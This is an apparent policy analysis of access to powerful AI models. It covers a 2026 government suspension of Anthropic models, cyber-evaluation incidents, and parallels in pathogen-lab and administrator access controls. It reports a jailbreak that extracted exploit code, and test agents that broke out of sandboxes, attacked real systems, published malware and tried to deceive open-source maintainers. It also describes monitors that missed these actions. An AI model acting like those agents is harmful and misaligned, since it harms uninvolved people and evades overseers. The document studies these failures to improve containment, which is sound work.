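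For security work, the serious loss was Mythos 5. Fable 5's classifiers already diverted most cyber requests to Opus 4.8, which stayed available throughout, so defenders who lost Fable 5 lost a strong general coding model but little cyber help. Even the loss of Mythos 5 may have been partial. IBTimes UK's *Reporters Debunk Anthropic Mythos NSA Breach Claims* claimed that some American Glasswing partners kept the older Mythos Preview. This fits Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected, but no other outlet appears to have confirmed it. Neither Gloster nor the executives estimated how many flaws went unfixed.

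Suspending access exactly as the order was worded would have harmed defenders too. Gloster said that security companies depend on engineers and researchers who are not US citizens, and that a blunt restriction could split up teams and push people towards less transparent workarounds. For example, if two of the six people investigating a break-in held temporary visas, the order would have required them to leave any work that used Mythos 5 to their colleagues.

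### The government's reasons

Lutnick said he was concerned that military-intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern could deploy the models, according to Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026). The immediate trigger was a report from Amazon, whose researchers had bypassed Fable 5's safeguards with prompts that got it to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. The administration also thought Anthropic had not taken the warning seriously enough, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026).

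Jeffrey Kessler, who heads the Bureau of Industry and Security, defended the decision before a House committee in July. He declined to confirm a report that Amazon's chief executive had raised the matter with the White House. He said the decision "wasn't based on a phone call" but on the government's evaluation of the risks of spreading the model, S&P Global (2026) reported.

Anthropic's statements support part of this case. It described Mythos 5 as better at finding and exploiting vulnerabilities than all but the most skilled human experts, and only safeguards kept those abilities from Fable 5's users. At launch it disclosed that the UK's AI Security Institute had made progress towards a universal jailbreak in a brief test. It built the distillation classifier because it had caught large-scale attempts to copy Claude's abilities for models in authoritarian countries. An official who believed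 the safeguards were starting to fail had reason to act quickly, since nobody can take back what a foreign agency has already copied.

### The objections

Anthropic argued that the Amazon technique exposed nothing special. In its tests, less capable models, including Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities, and all eight models it tried could also produce the exploit. Anthropic called the technique narrow because it worked on one kind of request. In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5*, the company warned that recalling models over such findings would halt nearly all new releases across the industry. The tests are good evidence about the particular flaws in Amazon's report, but weaker evidence that the technique could not have exposed more if someone else had used it. Anthropic also ran the tests itself.

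The order's limit on foreigners was also a poor match for the danger. The bypass gave Mythos 5's vetted users nothing new, because Anthropic had already lifted their cyber safeguards, and an American criminal could use it on Fable 5 as easily as a foreign one. Fear of copying by foreign agencies would explain the limit, but there is little public evidence to support that fear. *Did the US Government Just Set An AI Export Precedent* (Hoefer, 2026) notes that the report of a China-linked group gaining access to Mythos rests on a single source, and that Anthropic says officials never raised it.

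Lawyers questioned whether using a model over the internet is an export. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* explains that releasing controlled technology to a foreigner on US soil can count as exporting it to that person's home country. But Fable users see only the model's answers, not its weights or source code. In advisory opinions from 2009, 2011 and 2014, the bureau had said that remote access to cloud software is not an export, and Congress was considering a bill to give it power over such access. Commerce could reply that distillation lets users extract a model's abilities from its answers. The essay counters that the rules exempt object code, the form of a program that computers run, even though experts can laboriously reconstruct source code from it.

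Another problem was that the second provision concerns named countries, but Lutnick applied it to the whole world. Mayer Brown found that the models' reported capabilities gave a factual basis for concern about foreign military intelligence, but it found no precedent for a licence requirement covering every foreign person.

Members of Congress from both parties objected to the process. On 18 June, four House members asked Lutnick what evidence he had, whether Anthropic had been given a chance to fix the problem first, and what would have to change for access to return. Their letter also asked whether the department had followed the interagency and public-notice steps in the 2018 act (Office of Representative Liccardo, 2026). Kessler later confirmed that there had been no interagency review and said that orders sent by letter did not need one. Some critics suspected the administration's motives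 because the Defense Department had declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk in March, after a dispute over limits on military use (Fortune, 2026). But on 26 June OpenAI restricted its new GPT-5.6 to a small group of partners at the government's request, which suggests that officials' concern went beyond Anthropic.

On the public record, the worry about foreign use was reasonable, but the evidence for an emergency was weak and export law was a poor tool for the problem. Classified evidence could strengthen the case for an emergency, but it would not make nationality a good test of who might misuse a jailbreak.

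### How access came back

Anthropic's technical staff met officials on 15 June, and the two sides negotiated privately for the next two weeks. The Office of Senator Gillibrand complained about this secrecy in its *Senate AI Model Access Letter* (2026). On 26 June Lutnick lifted the licence requirement on Mythos 5 for organisations named in an annex to a new letter. Fatimah (2026), in *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*, reported that the annex named more than 100.

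The exemption covered those organisations' foreign employees and Anthropic's own, so nationality no longer mattered for anyone on the list. The government had replaced nationality, which Anthropic could not check, with an attribute Anthropic had recorded from the start. The model with fewer safeguards came back first because Anthropic knew who its users were.

| | 12 to 26 June | 26 to 30 June | From 1 July |
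|---|---|---|---|
| Fable 5, general public | Off | Off | On, with a stricter cyber classifier |
| Mythos 5, organisations on the government's list | Off | Permitted, as Anthropic restored each one | On |
| Mythos 5, other vetted partners | Off | Licence still needed for foreign users | No licence needed; Anthropic still coordinating their return with the government |

The letter of 30 June withdrew the controls on both models. In return, Anthropic agreed to look for and address security risks, to report malicious activity, and to work with the government on releases of Mythos, Fable and "future models", a phrase Alberto highlights in *Fable is Back*. Commerce kept the right to reimpose the licence requirement if Anthropic broke its commitments or "should circumstances change". Anthropic also promised government testers early access to its most capable models and a share of its computing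 capacity.

Anthropic added a classifier to Fable 5 that, by its own measurement, blocks the Amazon technique more than 99% of the time, but the classifier also stops more harmless requests during ordinary coding. People around the world could use the model again, and Anthropic announced no identity check or nationality limit. If Commerce sent the same letter again, Anthropic would probably have to switch Fable 5 off for everyone. It would know more about individual holders of Mythos models, because the Cyber Verification Program now checks their identity, but it would still rely on organisations to know their own staff.

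### Losing access without misconduct

Holders could not answer the concerns behind the June 2026 suspension, as they can in a revocation for misuse. A developer that suspects misuse has evidence about a particular account, and the holder can respond by explaining a strange login or cancelling a stolen key. In June, Commerce was concerned about the model and its possible foreign users, and it negotiated only with Anthropic. The only public court challenge by a customer came from Legion LegalTech, a Fable 5 user with employees in Canada, which sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. Lutnick withdrew the controls a week later.

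A holder's good record gives no protection against an order of this kind, so a security team needs a second model that its software can also switch to. The National Law Review advised companies to check whether any of their tools were still set to call a suspended model, and what those tools would do when the calls failed.

A developer that revokes access for misuse has reason to vet the holder again before restoring it. Anthropic had no such reason in June, since its partners were as trustworthy on the 30th as on the 12th, and it could in principle have readmitted them all as soon as the controls ended. But on the day Lutnick withdrew the licence requirement, Anthropic wrote that it was still coordinating with the government to bring back the wider group of American and international Glasswing partners. A European partner might therefore have remained without Mythos 5 after the legal bar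 was lifted, waiting for an approval that no published rule required.

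## Outside evaluators with safeguards switched off, and the halt of July 2026

In July 2026, six weeks after the Commerce Department's order, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) each stopped cyber tests that ran without misuse classifiers. AISI is a government body that tests models for dangerous abilities, often before their release. The models under test had attacked real people and organisations unconnected to the tests, though nobody had misused a grant.

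### Why evaluators test without classifiers

Some of AISI's work needs the safeguards on. Its red team tries to break through them, and once got hacking tips out of a new ChatGPT model in about six hours, according to The Indian Express' *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*. Other tests measure what a model could do if the safeguards failed, which a classifier would hide if left on. Developers want those results before release so they can decide which safeguards to add. The models usually keep their own safety training in these tests, so they can still refuse.

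Under such a grant, the evaluator may use the model only for testing. Each run sets an agent one challenge and ends when the evaluator shuts the machine down, and a pre-release test must finish before the launch. No other AI grant comes as close to being limited to a single task. AISI's eligibility, however, appears to be ongoing. AISI's *Incident Report* (2026) says that AISI can disable the classifiers "as a trusted testing partner" and gives no end date, and AISI's director has referred to "long-standing arrangements" with developers. AISI uses that eligibility for particular tests.

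METR's agreement to investigate Anthropic's incidents has a firmer time limit. Anthropic (2026) reported in September that it runs for eight weeks unless both sides agree to extend it. The agreement covers transcripts and conversations with staff.

### Three breaches and the halt of 23 July

On 21 July OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment and reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Anthropic then reviewed 141,006 of its own test runs and found three cases of a Claude model getting into the real systems of an outside organisation, which it described in *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026), published on 30 July.

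An evaluation company called Irregular had built all three tests. In each, the model had to break into a fictional company's machine and retrieve hidden information. Anthropic told the model in its prompt that it had no internet access, but a misunderstanding between the two companies had left it connected. Opus 4.7 took credentials from a real company and reached a database with several hundred rows of live data. Mythos 5 published a malicious software package that ran on 15 real systems in the hour or so it was online. An internal research model broke into a company's application, then stopped when it concluded that the target was real.

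Anthropic began the review on 23 July and stopped all cyber evaluations that day. It had found all three incidents by the 24th and notified Irregular and the victims on the 27th. Neither of the two victims it managed to reach had noticed anything. Anthropic later found a fourth breach, from January, in a set of transcripts the search had missed. It then scanned about 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

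### AISI's tests of 25 to 28 July

AISI ran seven models a total of 122 times to compare two cyber ranges, which are simulated networks for agents to attack. The developers' cyber classifiers were off, and AISI gave the agents open internet access so they could download tools and work under the same conditions as a human attacker. Virtual machines kept the agents away from AISI's other systems, and no agent tried to break out.

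Between 25 and 28 July, agents in ten of the runs took 19 actions against real targets on the internet.

| Model | Runs | Runs with unsanctioned actions | Actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | 43 | 9 | 17 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 35 | 1 | 2 |
| Five other models | 44 | 0 | 0 |

Mythos 5 went out of bounds in about one run in five, but those runs were not independent. One agent left accounts and messages online that later agents found and used, and most of the 19 actions were part of a single sustained effort. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a public open-source project and to deceive its maintainers, one of whom refused the code. AISI found no evidence of real-world harm, but wrote that several attempts had failed only narrowly, because people were alert.

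### Whether the halt covered AISI

The first of these actions came two days after Anthropic's halt. In July Anthropic wrote that it had "stopped all cyber evaluations", which, read literally, would include AISI's. In its August post, Anthropic said more narrowly that the halt covered its internal evaluations and external ones "of pre-release models". Selected partners had been using Mythos 5 since June, so it no longer counted as pre-release. AISI also still had access on 28 July, when it cut off its own staff. AISI's tests therefore took place during the halt but were most likely not covered by it.

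By 24 July Anthropic knew that Mythos 5, with its classifiers off and open internet access, had attacked real systems. If Anthropic had told AISI that day, AISI could have closed its network before the first unsanctioned action. Anthropic's July post does not mention AISI. Anthropic could not itself have stopped the run with OpenAI's model. AISI could also have reconsidered its set-up after OpenAI's disclosure on 21 July. It had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier, weaker models, and concedes that it "did not revisit that judgment quickly enough".

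### Honest holders and reckless agents

Developers vet applicants mainly to judge whether they would misuse the model. AISI would pass that check easily, and it was using its access for the approved purpose. The usual warning signs for revocation never appeared. There was no strange login, and a request to break into a network was unlikely to raise suspicion because cyber evaluations consist of such requests.

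On the morning of 28 July, AISI's security monitoring flagged unusual data that an agent was sending out of a test machine. Staff read through the agent's activity, declared an incident and ended every run within an hour of the alert. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models. AISI in effect suspended its own grant without waiting for Anthropic or OpenAI. But the alert came from general monitoring of its systems, and by then the unsanctioned activity had been going on for up to three days.

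The terms of a grant bind the people who accept them, but an agent has only the information in its prompt. None of the prompts in Anthropic's four incidents specified which systems were in scope. AISI had not told its agents to leave real people alone, and in some runs a faulty prompt made the exercise appear impossible to solve within the rules. Clearer instructions would have helped with some models. When Anthropic replayed parts of the Opus 4.7 incident with added clues that nobody had authorised the attack, the model went ahead with it much less often.

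Mythos 5 was harder to stop, and in Anthropic's replays it gave up only when the evidence that it was on the real internet was unambiguous. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) re-created the AISI test in simulation and found that the model often attacked even where, when asked directly, it said the attack would harm real people. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Mythos 5 began the attack in 83% of Anthropic's replays from one point in the AISI transcript, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. Järviniemi and colleagues found similar but less prominent failures in other developers' models.

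In July, Anthropic called its incidents closer to an operational failure than a model failure. By September, it had revised that view and blamed biased reasoning and recklessness as well as the open connection.

### Why the short grant did not help

The seven runs in Anthropic's four incidents each involved between 10 and 34 hours of active work, and the malicious package did its damage in about one hour. No evaluator could finish a serious test under a grant short enough to prevent that. A time limit reduces the number of chances for something to go wrong, but any run with an open connection can still go wrong. Ending a run also does not remove what the agent has left on the internet, as AISI found when later agents picked up an earlier agent's accounts.

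Willison (2026) called the attacks "entirely unsurprising" given open internet access and no classifiers. That is a fair criticism of AISI, which chose both conditions. Anthropic meant its tests to be sealed and got the same result, so intending to close the network is not enough unless somebody checks that it is closed.

Anthropic says the classifiers on Fable 5 would have blocked its three main incidents. An evaluator who turns such classifiers off to measure a model therefore has to limit the agent through its environment, by controlling which machines it can reach, whether it can contact strangers, and what shuts it down. These limits belong in the scope of a grant, alongside the domain, the model and the dates. Customers that run their own agents under Anthropic's Red Team tier need these limits too, and Anthropic already requires them to have outbound network controls.

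### The conditions for starting again

| | Anthropic and its outside evaluators | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Stopped | 23 July | 28 July |
| Restarted | By 31 August | Most work, in the week of 1 October |
| Who decided | Anthropic | AISI, with support from the National Cyber Security Centre |
| Internet access | Off by default, with exceptions case by case | Only with an active justification |
| Monitoring | Live, with the monitor able to end a run | Live, with the monitor able to flag or block actions |
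| Task design | Prompt states what is in and out of scope; evaluator confirms that the task is solvable | Extra checks that tasks are correctly specified and solvable |

It is uncertain how long Anthropic halted outside evaluations, though the dates allow at most 39 days. CNA's *Anthropic resumes AI cyber evaluations after Claude hacking incidents* says "several weeks", but Anthropic and Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026) both used that phrase for a separate pause in higher-risk training.

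Anthropic asks outside evaluators to confirm before every evaluation that the sandbox is sealed, and to have the model try to escape under close supervision before the real runs begin. Prompts must state the scope as an instruction, such as not to use the internet. The old prompts had made a claim about the environment, and when that claim proved false, the model had reason to doubt everything else it saw.

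For its own tests, Anthropic built a new classifier that detects attempts to escape the environment and unexpected internet access. When it detects either, it blocks the action, ends the task and alerts a person. Testers can leave it on while measuring hacking skill because it checks only where the agent is trying to go, regardless of how dangerous the work is.

The evidence behind the restart concerned containment. Anthropic searched recent internal evaluations and found no case of a model breaking out of its sandbox tooling, though it was still fixing misconfigurations it had found. It had not finished studying why the models had behaved as they did, and METR had not started its review. Restarting on that basis is reasonable if the containment works, since, as AISI (2026) put it in October, the environment must prevent harm whether or not the models behave as expected. Anthropic's later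 tests supported the emphasis on live blocking. Live monitors reliably caught the behaviour from the incidents, while monitors that read the model's reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case because the reasoning led them to treat the environment as simulated.

Outside evaluators are less certain to comply. Anthropic asked them to commit to the new practices but described no inspections. It was also still writing companion rules for partners who use Mythos 5 for purposes other than evaluation, although those partners' agents run without the same cyber safeguards.

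AISI set itself three conditions: tighter control of internet access, live monitoring and a review of how it designs tests. Its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) reports that AISI met them before restarting and describes the work as a first phase.

### Access that nobody renewed

In September AISI also lost access to new models, apparently for political reasons. Anthropic released Mythos 5.1 on 1 September without first giving it to AISI, the first time it had left the institute out. AISI's director, Henry de Zoete, told a parliamentary committee that no organisation outside the US had the model. ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic could withhold new AI models* cites reports that the White House then asked both companies to hold back the models they launched on 22 September until American authorities had tested them.

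By 12 October, AISI was testing the latest generation of models, according to the UK's AI minister, Kanishka Narayan. Asked how long that would last, he said that anyone relying on another country's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome", according to NDTV Profit's *UK To Evaluate AI Models Before Release, Reversing Trump Policy*. The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* notes that the agreements are voluntary. If an evaluator needs new access for each model, the developer can easily drop it by leaving it out of the next release, without revoking anything.

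### What the halt cost

AISI went about nine weeks without running its highest-risk cyber evaluations, but it still tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before release. The timing could have mattered more at Anthropic, which released Mythos 5.1 the day after announcing that outside evaluations had resumed. It is unclear how long American evaluators had with the model.

A serious argument for open testing is that a sealed range may understate what an attacker could do with a model, so a developer that relies on it may release the model with safeguards that are too weak. AISI's open test also exposed a fault whose severity Anthropic's pre-release checks had missed. But both organisations later reproduced the behaviour in simulation, where Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in roughly 80% of runs of one Anthropic test. A sealed range could have revealed the fault if it had included a task with no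 permitted solution. Simulation leaves some doubt about how a model would act if it were sure its targets were real, but that doubt does not justify testing on people who never agreed to take part.

Stopping was therefore right, but the halt could have been narrower for AISI. It already had fine-grained network controls on all its other evaluations, so suspending only the tests with open internet access would have prevented its incident and let the rest continue. Anthropic did not have that choice on 23 July, because it had just learned that it could not tell which of its supposedly sealed tests were sealed.

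## Expiring access in pathogen laboratories and computer administration

Few of the AI approvals described so far have a fixed expiry date, but fixed expiry is routine in two older fields. US government approval to handle the most dangerous pathogens lasts at most three years, and many organisations give their computer administrators full rights for only a few hours at a time.

### Three years for a named person in a registered laboratory

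Select agents are pathogens and toxins that the US government treats as a severe threat, such as the bacterium that causes anthrax. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the Department of Agriculture run the Federal Select Agent Program, which controls who may hold them.

A laboratory must register first. According to the Federal Select Agent Program, the registration certificate lists the agents the laboratory may hold, the work it may do with them, the people who may have access and the rooms involved. The laboratory must amend the certificate before changing any of these, and the government must reauthorise the certificate at least every three years.

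The laboratory then names the people who have a legitimate need for access. Each one sends a form and fingerprints to the FBI, which carries out a security risk assessment. The Federal Select Agent Program's *FAQ* describes the assessment as an electronic records check. The FBI looks for, among other things, an indictment or conviction for a crime that carries more than a year in prison, unlawful drug use, commitment to a mental institution or a dishonourable discharge. It also looks for nationals of countries that the State Department lists as sponsors of terrorism, unless they are permanent residents. Because the program collects this information before anyone gets access, it can apply the nationality rule person by person, which Anthropic could not do in June 2026.

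The Code of Federal Regulations section *Restricting access to select agents and toxins; security risk assessments*, as it stood in August 2026, limits an approval to three years, down from five in the 2005 text. A person has access if they could get hold of an agent, whether or not they ever touch one. A cleaner with a key to the freezer therefore needs approval, unless the laboratory provides an escort, adds further locks or moves the agents. By that test, an analyst whose employer has enabled Daybreak has access all day, even while the toggle is off.

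The program reminds the laboratory's responsible official, who answers to the government for compliance, 180, 90, 60 and 45 days before an approval expires. The holder sends the FBI a new form within the last 90 days, normally without new fingerprints. OpenAI's individual users had no such series of warnings in August 2026, and several found that their access to Daybreak was already gone.

At renewal, the FBI repeats its records check but does not ask whether the scientist's project is still running, so the laboratory has to notice when the scientist no longer needs access. A researcher whose anthrax project finishes after six months could keep her approval for another two and a half years if her employer forgets to remove her.

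The government must revoke the approval of anyone who falls into a barred category. It may also revoke or limit access if an agency reasonably suspects the person of links to terrorism, or if public health and safety require it. The holder has 180 days to appeal in writing but stays barred in the meantime. Neither Anthropic nor OpenAI publicly offers such an appeal to people with trusted access.

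When a laboratory itself ends someone's access, its responsible official must immediately notify the government and give the reasons. The removal takes effect when the program receives the notice, so a slow review cannot delay it. The official must also make sure the person can no longer get in, for example by collecting keys, changing locks and disabling passwords and cardkeys. If the person is visiting from another registered laboratory, that laboratory must tell the host immediately when it ends their access.

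### Why Bruce Ivins kept his access

In September and October 2001, someone mailed anthrax spores to two US senators and several news organisations. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. The FBI concluded that Bruce Ivins, a microbiologist at the Army's biodefence laboratory at Fort Detrick in Maryland, had acted alone. He took a fatal overdose in July 2008 as prosecutors prepared to seek an indictment, so the case never went to trial. According to CBS News, a National Research Council review found the spores consistent with those in Ivins's flask but did not consider the link definitive. Whether or not Ivins sent the letters, the Army missed warnings about him, and he worked with anthrax for years.

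The three-year approval did not exist in 2001. The National Academies note that the federal government had not systematically recorded which laboratories held anthrax, and that the 1996 law behind the program mainly governed transfers. The Army relied on its own vetting. In 2009 the chief judge of the federal court in Washington authorised a review of Ivins's mental health. The Expert Behavioral Analysis Panel, which had nine members, most of them psychiatrists, published the review as *The Amerithrax Case* (2011).

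The panel found that Ivins's psychiatric history would have disqualified him from a secret-level clearance, and so from working with anthrax, if the Army had known about it. According to CBS News' *Panel*, he left the history off his annual medical forms. He did name a psychiatrist he had seen about a year before the laboratory hired him in 1980. Investigators never interviewed her or read her records, although he had signed waivers allowing them to do so.

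| Date | Warning or event | Who knew | Effect on his access |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 1979 | He showed a dangerous side to a psychiatrist | The psychiatrist, whom he named on his forms | None |
| 2000 and 2001 | He emailed colleagues about paranoia and delusional thoughts | Mainly one colleague, who had left the laboratory | None |
| Early 2002 | A woman he had known in graduate school called him unstable | Federal investigators | None |
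| 1 November 2007 | The FBI searched his home | The FBI and the Army | He lost access to the Ames strain, the one in the letters |
| 17 March 2008 | He spilled a vaccine strain and went home to wash his trousers before reporting it | His supervisors | The Army deactivated his badge for all laboratories |

The emails, which investigators recovered from the laboratory's computers, come from the Department of Justice's *Amerithrax Investigative Summary* (2010). The summary is a prosecutor's account, but it quotes Ivins at length. CBS News' *Army Suspended Anthrax Suspect Last March* gives the last two dates from an Army report. The Federation of American Scientists' *Army Issues New Regulations on “Biological Surety”* (2008) repeats a Washington Post report that he kept laboratory access until 10 July, but the Army's accident report, dated the day after the spill, is probably better evidence.

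The search and the spill each forced someone at the laboratory to make a decision, but the earlier signs reached people who couldn't change his access or didn't tell those who could. The panel found that even in his last months at the laboratory, colleagues watched him deteriorate and reported nothing. The Army had narrowed his access to fit what the FBI suspected, but it still let him work with the milder vaccine strain for the four and a half months between the search and the spill, while he was under investigation for mass murder.

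An expiry date alone would probably not have stopped Ivins. The Army granted him a security clearance in September 2004, after the attacks, and an Army spokesman said that periodic reinvestigations were not required until 2009. The federal rule already required an FBI assessment by 2005, so he presumably passed one to keep working with the Ames strain. Seeing a therapist or sending disturbing emails does not put anyone in a barred category.

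The panel's verdict calls for some caution because its members knew the outcome and its chairman had consulted for the FBI on the investigation. Many people go through depression or paranoia and harm nobody. If the Army took pathogens away from every scientist who confided in a colleague, its scientists would stop confiding. In March 2008 it took a milder measure and moved Ivins to administrative duties while his badge was deactivated. Like a suspension that a developer can quickly reverse, this made acting on weak evidence less harmful.

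### Tighter rules after the letters

*Secret Reports* (Gordon and Engelberg, 2011) describes two reviews of Fort Detrick's security that outside specialists and Army auditors completed in 2002. New staff had worked with deadly germs before their background checks were finished. Two of the three laboratories on the base did not know about the Army's regulation on hazardous biological substances, and the third ignored it as outdated. In 2003 the Army laboratory adopted a "biosurety" program, with closer tracking of its stocks and regular medical, psychological and behavioural screening.

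The Army's revised regulation of July 2008 went further and listed personality traits that might disqualify someone, including arrogance, inflexibility and suspiciousness. Many harmless scientists would fit that list, and a supervisor could use it against someone he disliked. NSABB, a federal biosecurity advisory board, warned in *Enhancing Personnel Reliability among Individuals with Access to Select Agents* (2009) that a mandatory national reliability program could have unintended consequences for research.

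The Federal Register's *Possession, Use, and Transfer of Select Agents and Toxins* (2012) tightened the civilian rules for a smaller group of agents. It created Tier 1, for agents with the greatest potential for deliberate misuse and mass casualties, and required laboratories to assess people before giving them access. The agricultural rule in the Code of Federal Regulations also requires continuing assessment, in which people with access report conditions that might affect their own access and report on each other. The Federal Select Agent Program's *Suitability Assessment Program Guidance* describes the purpose as ensuring that people "continue to merit access". Each laboratory writes its own procedures, which partly addresses the advisory board's concern about a single national program.

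These rules address the silence around Ivins, though they still depend on colleagues being willing to speak up. OpenAI's equivalent for AI access is weaker because customers' duty to report begins only when they suspect their credentials have been misused.

### Administrator rights that last for hours

A network administrator can usually read almost any file, create accounts and switch off security software. If he holds those rights permanently, anyone who steals his login gets them too, even while he is off work. Just-in-time access reduces that risk by giving him the rights only while he is using them.

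Microsoft sells a service for this called Privileged Identity Management, which separates eligibility from activation, as Daybreak does. To activate a role, an eligible administrator may have to pass a second login check, type a reason, enter a support ticket number or wait for a colleague's approval, depending on how the organisation has set up the role. The organisation also sets how long an activation can last, up to 24 hours. The service logs who activated the role and why, and removes the role when the time runs out. Eligibility itself can be permanent or have an end date.

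An administrator who needs full rights for two hours, twice a week, would hold them for 168 hours a week if they were permanent, but for only four if he activated them when needed. An attacker who hijacked his session at a random moment would then find the rights switched on about 2.4% of the time. But an attacker who can also pass the activation check can turn them on at will. Much of the protection therefore comes from the second login check and the colleague's approval, and the Daybreak toggle requires neither.

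Even organisations that adopt just-in-time access usually keep some standing access. Microsoft recommends two emergency accounts with permanent top-level rights, in case a fault in the login system locks out every administrator. Organisations are supposed to store the accounts' credentials securely and raise an alert whenever anyone uses them.

*Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* (SP 800-53) sets out the general principles in a catalogue that the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) publishes and federal agencies use. Its least-privilege control limits users to the access they need for their assigned tasks, and an optional addition has the organisation review privileges at intervals and remove unneeded ones. An addition to the account-management control has the organisation disable accounts that have expired, no longer belong to anyone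 or have gone unused for a set period. NIST leaves most of the periods for each organisation to set, so two agencies could both apply the control while one disables unused accounts after 30 days and the other after a year.

### Offboarding, step by step

NIST's control on personnel termination covers the same ground as the pathogen laboratory's keys and cardkeys. In a company with a central login system, the work usually runs in this order:

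1. The personnel department records a leaving date, and the record triggers the rest. Without it, the computer staff may not hear that someone has gone.
2. An administrator, or software linked to the personnel records, disables the person's account. This prevents new logins.
3. The administrator ends live sessions. A person who is already logged in holds a token, a temporary pass that applications accept without asking for the password again. In Microsoft's login service such a token typically lasts about an hour. Someone whose account closes at 5 pm might still be reading files at 5:40, unless the application checks back with the login service.
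4. The administrator revokes the keys and longer-lived tokens that the person created or could have copied. A key that belongs to a project may keep working after its creator's account closes, and other software may depend on it, so the administrator has to issue a replacement first.

People most often skip step 4, because closing the account feels like the end of the job. Keys that expire quickly limit the damage, as Anthropic's seven-day keys do for its Defense Access tier.

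The sequence works well for an employee who resigns but badly for a contractor, who may appear only in the records of the agency that hired him. Transfers are harder still, because the employee remains in the personnel system and still needs an account. NIST has a separate control for transfers, which requires the organisation to confirm that the person still needs their existing access. When an employer dismisses someone it distrusts, it should finish all four steps before or during the meeting, because a resentful former employee has the strongest reason to use any remaining access in the hours afterwards.

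### Old accounts and unread reviews

Fort Detrick also had one of the better-documented failures at the first step. In 2002 a team from Sandia National Laboratories examined the Army laboratory's staff lists. Gordon and Engelberg report that the base's personnel database included 80 people who had left and omitted 213 who worked there. A separate human-resources roster included 56 people who had left and omitted 12 current staff. Automatic removal based on either list would have missed dozens of people who had left. Sandia cautioned that conflicting lists did not necessarily amount to a security weakness, and being on a roster did not prove that someone still had a working badge.

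In a more recent audit, from January 2023, the inspector general of the US Interior Department reported that the department had not disabled unused accounts promptly or enforced its limits on password age, which left more than 6,000 additional active accounts open to attack. That figure covers both failings, so the number of unused accounts was presumably smaller.

Periodic access reviews are supposed to catch these leftovers. A manager receives a list of people and their rights and marks each one to keep or remove. For *To Authorize or Not Authorize*, Jaferian, Rashtian and Beznosov (2014) interviewed people who do this work and found that they struggled with its scale, its technical complexity and their own mistakes. The paper also compares a new review screen with two commercial systems in a test with 340 participants. The new screen was more efficient in five of seven tasks, but more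 accurate in only one and less accurate in another. Better software can apparently speed up a review without making the decisions much better. Because participants worked through test scenarios, the study did not measure how often real managers approve a list unread. Most of the figures quoted on that come from companies that sell review software and benefit from alarming numbers.

Managers' incentives make this habit likely. If a manager receives 300 entries and three of them should be removed, approving everything takes a few seconds and is right for 99% of them. An employee who loses access by mistake complains right away, while a leftover account draws no complaints until someone misuses it. The screeners who did not interview Ivins's psychiatrist may have faced similar incentives, since they had completed the form and nothing went visibly wrong for two decades.

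Microsoft's access reviews let an organisation choose whether people keep or lose their rights if the reviewer never responds. Removing those rights by default makes access expire when a review is neglected, but it doesn't stop a reviewer from approving everyone without checking. Short lists do more to prevent this. Anthropic's upper cyber tiers, limited to 75 and 25 seats, would give a reviewer few enough names to consider one at a time.

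An access review can also fail because it starts from the list of approved holders, which omits anyone who got access without approval. The Federation of American Scientists' *USAMRIID Suspends Select Agent Research* describes how the Fort Detrick laboratory halted its work on select agents in February 2009. Its staff had been checking that they could find every item in the database, but the Army wanted them to match every item in the laboratory to a database entry. The staff's method could not find a vial that nobody had recorded. Similarly, in 2025 a reviewer at Anthropic could have confirmed every approved exemption from the biological classifiers and still missed the 50,000 contractors, who had never been through that approval. To find them, the reviewer would have had to start from the traffic that ran without classifiers and check that each part of it had been approved.

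### Where the comparison with AI access fails

When a pathogen worker's access ends, the laboratory can check whether any vials are missing. The program recommends reviewing the inventory and entry records for this purpose after some removals, depending on the person's role and conduct. If nothing is missing, the former worker probably left without the means to cause an outbreak. When an AI developer revokes access, it can prevent further answers but cannot recover those the user has already saved or remembers.

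The contrast is less sharp than it looks, because Sandia's team found that a vial count is poor evidence about small thefts. A malicious worker can remove a little material and grow more to replace it, leaving the inventory correct. An AI developer can be better off here, because it can keep the full text of every exchange and read months later exactly what a holder obtained, unless it stores no conversations, as with some of Anthropic's customers. Computer administration falls in between, since an organisation can often undo an administrator's changes from backups but can't take back a file he has copied.

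The FBI can search criminal and intelligence records that private companies cannot see. Anthropic and OpenAI can check passports and business registrations, and Anthropic brings in the US government only for its top tier. Pathogens stay in locked, registered rooms, while customers can use a model from anywhere their credentials work. An approved laboratory worker can escort an unapproved visitor and stop them from opening a freezer. The closest AI equivalent is the live monitor that Anthropic and AISI now run during cyber tests, which can block an action as it happens.

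Three years is also a reasonable term for access to anthrax because anthrax changes little in that time, but AI models change much faster. If a three-year approval covered future models, as Anthropic's cyber grants do, it could span a dozen or more releases, and the holder's last records check might predate nearly all of them. A developer that copied the laboratories' fixed term would also need to repeat the check before the term ended in some cases, for example when it released a model markedly better at causing harm.

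## Standing grants and task-bound grants compared

Of the cases described so far, only the evaluators' individual test runs, the pathogen laboratories and the computer administrators are subject to a fixed limit. The table's last column shows who can end the access.

| Case | Limits used | Stated end | Re-vetting | Trigger for removal | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's feedback contractors | Domain, by accident | None | None | Anthropic found the gap | Anthropic |
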